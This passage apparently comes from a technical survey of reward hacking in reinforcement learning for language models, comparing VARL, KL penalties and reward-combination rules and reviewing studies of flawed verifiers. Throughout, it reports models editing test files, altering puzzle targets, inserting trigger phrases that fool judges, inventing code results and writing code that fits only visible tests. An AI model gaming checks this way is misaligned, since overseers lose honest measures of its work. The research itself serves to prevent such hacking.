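However, the final hacking rate is lower than the formula predicts. A policy that matched these demonstrations perfectly would hack in 10% of its passing outputs, or about 7% of all outputs at 60% accuracy. Exploration may explain the difference. Once the discriminator has made hacks rare, GRPO has few to reinforce, because it can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples. If so, the low rate depends partly on how training happened to go, and another run could settle at a higher rate. Damani and colleagues don't claim that VARL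 will always prevent reward hacking.

The gold reward may also miss some hacks. It runs the returned solution file against the original test, but the solution file contains the target number, which the policy can change. When Khalifa and colleagues trained the same 3B model with reinforcement learning and no SFT, it hacked in about 60% of its outputs, and every hack changed the target to a number the model could reach. If VARL's gold reward takes the target from the returned file, it would count these hacks as honest solutions. The effect is probably small, because SFT on o4-mini's output seems to steer models toward editing the test instead. In the same study, a 7B model that had gone through SFT almost never changed the target.

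Simpler remedies exist for this loophole. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the demonstrations before SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78%. Filtering might not be enough for the 3B model, which learned to cheat without any demonstrations. Training could also penalize altering the files, which an ordinary file comparison can detect. Both remedies require someone to know what the cheating looks like, whereas VARL's discriminator was given no description of it and had to learn to detect it from demonstrations that were mostly free of hacks.

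### Why a KL penalty doesn't do the same job

The obvious alternative to VARL is SFT on the demonstrations followed by RLVR with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Damani and colleagues tested this on stories and on Countdown-Code with coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and used a coefficient of 0.001 for VARL. On Countdown-Code, the hacking rate was above 96% at every setting, compared with about 1% for VARL. On stories, a stronger penalty kept the outputs more human-like but limited the win rate, and even with the strongest penalty the outputs were further from human stories than VARL's were.

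*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives some theoretical support for that trade-off, showing that a KL penalty preserves some of the starting model's diversity but lowers accuracy in training. It also shows that the penalty can hinder learning if the starting model is weak.

Damani and colleagues blame the mismatch described earlier between a penalty on tokens and properties of whole outputs. On Countdown-Code, only a few tokens determine whether an answer is honest. The discriminator evaluates the finished files and can learn to weight those tokens appropriately.

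Summed over tokens, the penalty does take the whole output into account, but only through its probability under the reference model. A bad output can therefore receive a small penalty if the reference model would sometimes have produced it. Suppose the SFT model hacks a certain puzzle 1% of the time and solves it honestly 20% of the time. A policy that always hacks in the SFT model's way has a divergence of $\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$, while one that always solves the puzzle honestly in the SFT model's way has a divergence of $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.6$. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.046 for hacking and 0.016 for solving honestly, and either one raises the proxy reward by about 0.8. The difference of 0.03 favors the honest policy, but it is too small to matter if hacking is easier to learn.

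By the same arithmetic, a coefficient of 0.2 would penalize hacking this puzzle by 0.92, enough to make it unattractive. That coefficient is 20 times the largest one in the experiment, so the 96% figure is evidence only against weak penalties. But on a harder puzzle that the SFT model solves honestly only 1% of the time, a penalty this strong would discourage learning to solve it as much as learning to hack it.

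In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue more generally against relying on this kind of penalty. They prove that if the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, a KL constraint can't be relied on to control an advanced agent. They say current systems are too weak to fail in exactly the way the theory describes, but their experiment with a language model suggests the concern is relevant in practice.

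VARL is one of several proposed replacements for the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward solutions where small changes to the policy's parameters have little effect on the reward, on the theory that the reward is more accurate there. It reports better results than a KL penalty in several settings, including mathematics tasks graded by a language model. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalizes changes in the occupancy measure instead of in the choice of each action, and reports that this can prevent reward hacking while true reward still rises. VARL also works on the distribution over whole answers, but it compares them with the demonstrations after the feature map has discarded the differences that don't matter, so its success depends heavily on choosing the map well.

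## Adding, multiplying and capping the two scores

VARL multiplies the verifier's verdict by the discriminator's score. One could also add the two, let one adjust the other within limits, or aim for the score an expert's answer receives. In the table, $v$ is the verdict (1 or 0), $s$ is a second score from a discriminator or a reward model, $w$ is an adjustable weight, and $s_E$ is the value of $s$ for a reference answer to the same prompt.

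| Rule | Reward | Favors | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $v + ws$ | Passing, with credit for resemblance even after a failure | A hack passes far more often than honest work |
| Product | $v\,s$ | Passing outputs with a high second score | Honest work hardly ever passes |
| Bands | $v$ plus or minus a little, depending on $s$ | Any accepted output over any rejected one | The verifier accepts bad outputs |
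| Target | $-(s-s_E)^2$ | Outputs that score what the reference scores | The policy could beat the reference |
| Threshold | $v+1$ if $s>s_E$, otherwise $v-0.5$; failures get 0 | Passing outputs that beat the reference | Good answers rarely pass, or $s$ is easy to inflate |

### A sum and a product on the same puzzle

Other training recipes also use weighted sums. For example, Moonshot AI added a length reward to the original reward, with an explicit weight, when training its 2025 model Kimi k1.5, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

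Suppose a policy has two ways to approach a Countdown-Code puzzle. If it edits the test file, it always passes, but the discriminator gives it only 0.02. If it does the arithmetic, it passes 20% of the time, and the discriminator gives it 0.5 whether it passes or not. With a weight of 1, the average rewards are:

| Rule | Hacking | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70 |
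| Product | 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

The sum favors hacking and the product favors honest work. More generally, let $p$ be the pass rate of honest work, $s_h$ its resemblance score, and $s_k$ the score of a hack that always passes. Honest work earns more on average when:

$$\text{sum:}\quad p + s_h > 1 + s_k \qquad\qquad \text{product:}\quad p > \frac{s_k}{s_h}$$

With the numbers above, honest work has to pass more than 52% of the time to outscore the hack under the sum, but only more than 4% of the time under the product. If the policy solves a puzzle honestly 1% of the time, the product averages 0.005 for honest work and 0.02 for the hack, so the product also favors hacking on that puzzle.

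GRPO compares individual outputs, not long-run averages, so the group matters as well. Take eight outputs: one honest success, one hack and six honest failures. Subtracting the group's mean, as VARL does, gives these advantages:

| Rule | Honest success | Hack | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +0.81 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Product | +0.435 | −0.045 | −0.065 |

The sum reinforces the hack even though the group contains an honest solution, while the product slightly discourages the hack. If the group has one hack, seven failures and no honest success, the hack's advantage is +0.455 under the sum and +0.0175 under the product. The product's smaller advantage depends on leaving out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. With the division, the hack would get +2.65 under either rule, because only the order of the rewards matters in a group with two distinct values.

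With a larger weight on resemblance, the sum can favor honest work. In this example, honest work scores higher than cheating once $w$ exceeds $(1-0.2)/(0.5-0.02) \approx 1.67$. Above about 2.08, it scores higher even if it never passes, which the product can't achieve. But a weight tuned to stop one kind of cheating can also reward plausible failure more than success. In bug fixing, a weight of 2.1 would give 1.89 to a broken patch that looks human, with a resemblance score of 0.9, and only 1.21 to a working rewrite with a resemblance score of 0.1.

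Damani and colleagues compared the product with an equally weighted sum. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, but the product did much better on Countdown-Code. They suggest that the sum works in bug fixing because the discriminator's score rises smoothly as edits get smaller. A simpler reason to expect similar results is that the sum only adds 1 to each passing patch's score, so a passing patch with a score of 0.9 beats one with a score of 0.1 by 0.8 under both rules. The rules differ in how they compare passes with failures, and in competition programs it is hard to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

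With equal weights, every passing output earns at least 1 and every failing output earns less than 1, so the sum ranks passes above failures just as the product does, although they also say that the sum doesn't explicitly put correctness first. The problem on Countdown-Code is closer to the sum relying too much on the pass verdict. A hack can always obtain that verdict, which supplies most of the reward, and a low resemblance score takes away very little. The ablation covers only equal weights, so it leaves open whether a better-tuned sum would also have prevented hacking.

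*VeriGate* (2026) includes a similar comparison for rewards on individual reasoning steps. One variant added the verifier's verdict, with a weight between 0 and 1, to the score of every step. This variant worked less well than the paper's main method, which uses the verifier as a gate.

### Keeping the second score inside the verifier's verdict

Multiplying the scores discards the second one whenever the verifier rejects an output, which loses useful information if the verifier often rejects good ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 750 answers to mathematics problems with awkward answer formats. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but missed almost a third of the correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematical solutions, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers at its loosest threshold, but also 46.4% of the wrong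 ones.

Their method, HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization), uses the reward model only to rank answers that received the same verdict. The second score here comes from a trained reward model rather than from demonstrations, but the rule for combining it would work with either. For each prompt, HERO splits the group into accepted and rejected answers and rescales the scores within each part:

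$$u = \frac{s-\min s}{\max s-\min s+\epsilon}, \qquad \hat r = \begin{cases}1+\beta(2u-1) & \text{if accepted}\\ \alpha(2u-1) & \text{if rejected}\end{cases}$$

The minimum and maximum cover only answers with the same verdict, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, accepted answers get between 0.95 and 1.05 and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. Suppose two accepted answers score 6 and 2 on the reward model and three rejected ones score 5, 2 and −1. The accepted answers get about 1.05 and 0.95, and the rejected ones about 0.05, 0 and −0.05. The rejected answer that scored 5 therefore stays far below the accepted one that scored 2. A weighted sum can't guarantee that accepted answers rank above rejected ones, because reward-model scores have no fixed range. With a weight of 0.9 on the verdict and 0.1 on the reward model, a rejected answer that scores ten points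 higher than an accepted one on the reward model gets a higher total.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. With $\sigma_u$ for the standard deviation of the scores on a prompt and $\bar\sigma$ for its running average, every reward in the group is multiplied by:

$$w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+\exp\big(-k(\sigma_u-\bar\sigma)\big)}$$

If the weights run from 0.5 to 2, a prompt with average variation gets 1.25. This weight scales every score in the group equally, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel it. The weighting can therefore matter only if the algorithm skips the division or applies the weight to the advantages afterwards. The division would also turn the small score differences in an all-rejected group into full-sized advantages, so the reward model alone would determine what the policy learns from that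 prompt.

Tao and colleagues first ran SFT on 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, so no human expert or stronger model wrote the demonstrations. They then trained on 2,000 problems that were all easy to verify, all hard to verify, or half of each. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
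|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | n/a | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

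HERO did best in every setting. With OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, a weaker model, it beat the better of the two single rewards by about 2 to 6 points. Oddly, its advantage on the hard-to-verify tests was largest after training on easy-to-verify problems (9.2 points) and smallest after training on hard-to-verify ones (2.3 points). "Hard to verify" here means only that the answers come in formats that rule-based matching can't handle. Each problem still has a reference answer, and GPT-4o graded the tests by checking for equivalence. The results therefore don't show that the method would work on stories or on the style of a patch.

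The bands make a clear difference on HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify tests. After training on easy-to-verify problems, HERO scored 73.2%, while plain weighted sums scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, about the same as the verifier alone (61.0%). Replacing the 7B reward model with a stronger 72B one lowered HERO's score slightly, to 71.4%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected answers. In an ablation that kept a flat reward for accepted answers, graded scores for rejected ones raised accuracy on the hard-to-verify tests from 62.2% to 68.4%. These scores, which VARL's gate sets to zero, can separate a correct answer in an unusual format from nonsense, and they give GRPO something to learn from when the verifier rejects the whole group.

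Training collapsed when the reward model was the only reward on hard-to-verify problems. The average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost nothing by step 150. The reward-model rows in the table presumably come from checkpoints before such a collapse.

HERO would be a poor choice for Countdown-Code, because a hack that passes the verifier would score at least 0.95 even if it barely resembled the demonstrations. Honest attempts that pass 20% of the time would average at most 0.2 × 1.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.25. HERO's bands suit a verifier that rejects some good outputs but rarely accepts bad ones. VARL multiplies the two scores, which offers some protection when the verifier accepts bad outputs.

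### Aiming for the expert's score

All the rules so far reward a higher second score without limit or up to the top of its range. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, set a target instead. Their method is called reward calibration from demonstration. For each prompt, the reward model scores both the policy's output $y$ and the demonstration $y_E$, and the policy's reward is the squared difference with its sign flipped:

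$$r(x,y) = -\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y_E)\big)^2$$

Calibration rewards an output with the negative squared difference between its score and the demonstration's. If the demonstration scores 4, an output that scores 4 gets 0, and outputs that score 3 or 5 both get −1, so the policy gains nothing from finding text that the reward model rates absurdly highly. Calibration only matters for graded scores. On a pass-or-fail check, an output's score $v$ is either 0 or 1, so if the demonstration passes, $-(v-1)^2$ equals $v-1$, which is the original score shifted by a constant.

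In one experiment with Llama 2 7B, the reward was the average log-likelihood that a frozen copy of the model assigned to the policy's text. Maximizing it produced repetitive text to which the frozen model assigned extremely high likelihood. With human-written Wikipedia passages as demonstrations, calibration brought the policy's average reward within 1% of the passages' average. This match held for text well beyond the 320-token limit used in training.

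They also trained the same model to write positive film reviews, with human reviews as demonstrations and a small sentiment classifier as the reward model. Maximizing the classifier's score without a KL penalty gave almost perfect scores, but a Llama 70B judge rated the reviews close to zero for naturalness. Calibration produced reviews that were about as natural as SFT's and more often positive. A KL penalty could also do well, but finding a suitable coefficient required a sweep, and small changes to it altered the results considerably.

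In the third experiment, a 7B Alpaca model summarized Reddit posts. The "demonstrations" were machine-generated summaries that annotators had preferred to an alternative. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the summaries, and the Llama judge rated them from 0 to 1.

| Training | Reward-model score | Length (tokens) | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations themselves | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
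| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Maximize score | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Calibrate score | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Maximize score with tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Calibrate score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Calibrating only the score gave almost exactly the right score, but the summaries were more than three times too long. Many different outputs can get the same score, so matching it doesn't control their other properties. For several scores, Rita and colleagues calibrate each one separately, rescale the results to a common spread, and add them. Calibrating length as well brought the average to 39 tokens, without the search for a weight that the ordinary sum required. This could be very useful to someone who has good examples but doesn't know how to weigh quality against length.

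Like discriminator rewards, calibration discourages the policy from beating the expert. A patch that the reward model correctly rates above the maintainer's loses as much reward as one that falls equally short. The summarization results don't show a benefit that makes up for this drawback, since maximizing the score gave summaries that the judge rated just as highly. Rita and colleagues measure success partly by how closely the judge's ratings match those of the demonstrations, which counts better summaries as errors. Using $\min(R(x,y), R(x,y_E))$ as the reward would avoid the penalty, because it stops rising at the expert's score but doesn't fall beyond it.

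An earlier approach by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) also limits the scores. According to Rita and colleagues, it finds the point at which a higher score no longer means better work, then adjusts the weights of the rewards to avoid exceeding it. Finding that point takes extra computation and a gold-standard measure of quality. Calibration uses the demonstration's score instead of that point, which takes less computation but doesn't show how far the reward model can be trusted.

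### Passing the check and beating a reference

A more recent rule uses a reference score as a minimum. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions in Russian, using programs to check constraints such as format and length. Their policy learned to satisfy the checks with almost empty answers. When asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies, with the answer written as an acrostic on "EXAMPLE", it wrote only the seven letters, each on a separate line.

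They fixed this with the threshold rule from the opening table. When the verifier reward for a pass is 1, a passing answer gets 2 if its reward model score beats the threshold and 0.5 if it doesn't. A failing answer gets 0. The empty acrostic therefore still earns more than a thoughtful answer that breaks the format. Full answers that beat the threshold whenever they pass earn more on average than the empty acrostic's 0.5 only if they pass more than 25% of the time.

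With an 8B model, Tsymboi and colleagues compared three sources for the threshold. Strict accuracy on individual instructions was 79.1% with reference answers, 79.3% with the SFT model's own answers, and 80.2% with the average score of eight answers from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. These differences are small, and a length penalty without any threshold reached 79.4%. The benchmark checks only formal constraints, so it doesn't measure how much more useful the answers became.

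For general conversation, they multiplied the reward-model score by a length penalty. Here the reference was the length of the large model's answer. Multiplication has a pitfall when scores can be negative, because halving a score of −2 raises it to −1 and turns the penalty into a bonus. Their formula uses the sign of the score to avoid this:

$$R \;\rightarrow\; R\,\big(1-\text{sgn}(R)\,c\big), \qquad 0\le c\le 1$$

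With $c=0.5$, a score of 2 falls to 1 and a score of −2 falls to −3. Before this change, the 8B policy had padded its answers by adding extra questions and answering them. With the penalty and a KL coefficient raised from 0.001 to 0.01, its win rate on a Russian conversation benchmark rose from 74.9% after SFT to 86.0%. Its answers averaged 1,220 tokens instead of 1,388.

They chose not to combine the rewards for different skills. When they trained an 8B model on instruction following and function calling together, instruction-following accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.1%, but the English function-calling score fell from 61.2% to 54.5%. Adding the reward for general conversation restored function calling but lowered instruction following to 68.7%. For the final 32B model, they trained a separate policy on each reward, starting from the same SFT model, and then merged the weights of the three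 policies. This avoids choosing a rule for adding up the rewards, but it suits skills that belong to different prompts, whereas a bug fix has to be correct and easy to review at the same time.

### Learning one reward from demonstrations and preferences

Instead of combining two finished scores, one can use both kinds of data to train a single reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, do this with demonstrations and human preferences, meaning pairs of outputs that people have ranked. Leaving out a discount factor, the reward $R_\theta$ solves:

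$$\max_\theta\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_\theta(x,y^+)-R_\theta(x,y^-))}}\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The preference term trains the reward to score the preferred output $y^+$ above the other output, $y^-$. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would prefer $y^+$. The demonstration term trains the reward so that its best policy makes the expert's outputs probable, which is the inverse reinforcement learning problem that RARO solves approximately. The parameters $\theta$ belong to the reward and affect the policy only through the second line. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and improving the reward's fit to both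 datasets.

When $w=0$, the demonstrations have no effect and the problem separates into InstructGPT's two steps, fitting a reward model to preferences and then optimizing a policy against it. Unlike the weight in a sum of rewards, $w$ determines how much each dataset influences the reward during fitting, and the policy then receives one score on one scale.

Preference pairs and demonstrations can make up for each other's gaps. A reward model trained on few preference pairs may be inaccurate, and without joint training it would not use the accurate description of good work in the demonstrations. Demonstrations show acceptable work but don't mark where it becomes unacceptable, which Li and colleagues consider a particular problem in safety. They acknowledge that joint training may need considerably more computation. The conference version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations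 and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), reports large improvements over existing methods on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data is much scarcer than the other.

A verifier could supply the ranked pairs by ranking a passing output above a failing one for the same prompt. The learned reward would then estimate correctness instead of checking it, so unlike VARL's gate or HERO's bands, it could score a broken patch above a working one.

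## How models exploit a flawed verifier, and when demonstrations prevent it

Gates, bands and weighted sums all depend on the verifier's verdict, which is sometimes wrong. A false positive rewards a bad output, and a false negative denies a good one its reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors affect correct or incorrect outputs by chance, while systematic errors depend on the prompt or on something in the output, such as its format or a particular word. Random errors mostly slow training down, because the policy can't cause them. But a policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives and to trigger systematic false positives.

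### How often verifiers are wrong

Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, because they compare a final answer with a reference and can fail one written in unfamiliar notation. Gupta and Joshi report that in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), such checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer in mathematics but rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on how a checker is configured. When another audit in their synthesis rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, four setups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

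The next table shows both error rates for three verifiers, as Gupta and Joshi report them. The first two rows come from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

| Verifier | Tested on | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
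| AceMath-7B-RM | Correct answers and corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The last row seems inconsistent with the HERO experiments, where the same reward model accepted 46.4% of wrong answers at its loosest threshold. A reward model's error rates depend on the threshold and on which wrong answers it is tested on.

Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejects, though only about half of those programs were actually wrong. The problem is worse when a program is deliberately searching for ways past the tests. Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an automated attacker that looks for incorrect patches the tests will accept. It found one on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub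 issues, and on 18.4% when limited to a single attempt. Rajan confirmed these patches by running them against the reference patch. The figure for R2E-Gym, a training set, is at least 25%, but it rests on a weaker check. Both figures are shares of tasks on which an attacker can succeed, so they aren't comparable with the table, which counts ordinary answers. Having a language model write more tests is not a safe fix, since 61.9% of the model-written tests in this audit wrongly rejected the reference patch.

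Language models that grade answers also err toward accepting them, and some false positives are very easy to trigger. Answers that contained only a stray symbol or a generic opening phrase raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that model-based verifiers are more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but more vulnerable to hacking during training. It recommends verifiers that output a classification rather than ones that write out a judgment, because the classifiers were much harder to fool.

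Nearly all of these rates were measured on fixed sets of outputs, but a policy's outputs change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without a reference answer, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Still, a high error rate doesn't guarantee exploitation. In one study, a policy was trained on the leaky MBPP tests, which inflated its training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected its accuracy on held-out problems, and the false positives did not spread over 800 steps.

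### What makes a false positive exploitable

Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add three to six decimal numbers, a task where exact checking is easy. They deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. The table shows each model's percent accuracy on new problems after training.

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
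| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with a certain programming term | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The false negative did little harm because the models learned to use another format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified.

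The false positives did lasting damage. With the 10% tolerance, almost every output earned a reward by about step 50. This left GRPO-style training with no differences in reward to learn from, so accuracy stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a *plateau*. The polite word also led to a plateau, because the model put it at the start and still did the arithmetic mostly correctly. The programming term caused a *collapse*. To use it, the model started writing code it could not run and then inventing the result, and training reinforced this habit along with the term. The same pattern appeared with OLMo3-32B.

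To tell these cases apart, they define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. It is the average advantage, computed with a perfect verifier, of the outputs $S_t$ that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average to begin with. They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-token phrases, one training run for each. Four of those runs show how the trigger's frequency and its conditional advantage work together:

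| Trigger phrase | Outputs with it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic step, less common | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| Arithmetic step, more common | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| Echoes the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases are about equally bad signs. The less common one faded and did no harm, while the more common one took over until the model just repeated its prompt. The exact figures come from single runs, so they are not very reliable, but the same pattern holds across the full set of phrases.

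A policy also can't exploit a verifier's flaw if it never produces the output that triggers the flaw. When Egashira and colleagues planted the programming term in the verifier for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never produced the term, and training went as it would have with a perfect verifier.

The payoff matters as much as the frequency. When the verifier accepted the programming term only half the time, the models no longer exploited it, probably because honest attempts at the arithmetic soon pass more than half the time and so earn more reward on average. GRPO reinforces a trigger on average only if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the other responses in the group.

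A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. Egashira and colleagues halved the verifier's tolerance for near misses by accepting only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The verifier made fewer errors at the start of training, but final accuracy was worse, apparently because the one-sided tolerance taught the models to overshoot or undershoot.

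Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped. Using it on every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, turn these two factors into a forecast that one can make before training. They measure how often the starting policy produces a pattern (its *propensity*, $\hat p$) and how often the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer (its false positive rate, $f$). With $N$ outputs per training step, the pattern's *exposure* is the number of rewards it can expect to collect in each step:

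$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,f$$

Suppose the policy writes one pattern in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, while a second pattern appears in 0.3% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. In a training step with 256 answers, the first pattern is rewarded about 3.1 times on average and the second about 0.7 times. The policy should therefore learn to exploit the first pattern before the second, even though an answer with the second pattern is three times as likely to fool the judge.

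Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, seven judges, and 14 families of degenerate answers that contain no real mathematics. The original model almost never wrote such answers (19 times in 174,760 responses), and it did not learn to exploit them within 300 steps of training. They therefore added the patterns to the data for a short round of SFT, with each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and then ran GRPO with the judge as the only reward.

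The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take off had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took off in these runs. Six further runs had just two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors predicted different winners. The pattern with the higher exposure took off first in all six.

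The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. A verifier fine-tuned for the job had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, yet the policy exploited it on hard problems in all three runs. The model it was fine-tuned from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but accepted the degenerate answers less often, and the policy exploited it in one of three runs.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the base policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures up to 9.4 went nowhere. GRPO gives a rare success a larger advantage than a common one, so a hack gains most when nearly everything else in the group fails. With $q$ for the share of the starting policy's outputs that the judge accepts, Lyu and colleagues refine the score to:

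$$\hat p\,\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The score is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the average output. In one run, the exposure formula picked a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all outputs. The pattern earned barely more reward than the average output, and it never became common.

The forecast covers only the first exploit. Once a pattern fills most of each group, the group's average acceptance rises to that pattern's own rate, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then displace it, as happened in several runs. The evidence comes from a single small policy with planted patterns and problems with integer answers, so it shows that such audits can work but not that they would find the flaws a large model would discover on its own.

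### A few hacks in the demonstrations

Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns, but hacks can also get into fine-tuning data by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 Countdown-Code solutions from o4-mini, which sometimes tampered with the tests when it couldn't solve a puzzle. They followed common practice and kept every solution that passed. That filter can't remove successful hacks, which pass by definition, and 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 solutions were hacks.

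Before any SFT, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on eight models from the Qwen and Llama families, and two learned to hack. They then ran SFT on the other six with the o4-mini data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking started near zero in all six. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B it rose to between 80% and 90% of outputs, while true accuracy fell. It stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and near zero in Llama-3.1-8B, although the paper says at one point that all the models learned to exploit the loophole.

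A second experiment, on three small models, kept the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and varied the share that were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking in about 80% of its outputs whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, but it reached that level sooner when the share was higher. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the level at which hacking stabilized, which was about 19% of outputs when the share was 5% and about half when it was higher.

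So few examples may matter because they lead the model to hack often enough during training for the reward to reinforce hacking. Each training step had 256 outputs, according to the published settings. If the fine-tuned model copied the hacks at their rate in the data, it would produce about three per step, and the test harness would reward every one. That rate is above Lyu and colleagues' threshold of 1.92, although a threshold from one small model and a different task may not carry over. The effect would be stronger because o4-mini tended to cheat on puzzles it couldn't solve. A model that copies this habit will cheat mostly where honest solutions are rare, so its hack will often be the only output in the group that passes. Neither study tested this explanation.

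The cheating also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models programming problems from HumanEval with a few of the tests visible. Cheating here meant writing code that fits only the visible tests, which the models had rarely seen in demonstrations. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. A language model identified the cheating, and its labels agreed fairly well with human ones. Penalizing hacks on Countdown-Code lowered the share from 38% to as little as 15%.

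Telling the model not to touch the tests worked badly. One instruction left true accuracy near 40%, and a stricter one reduced it to zero. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving.

### Hacks must look different from expert work

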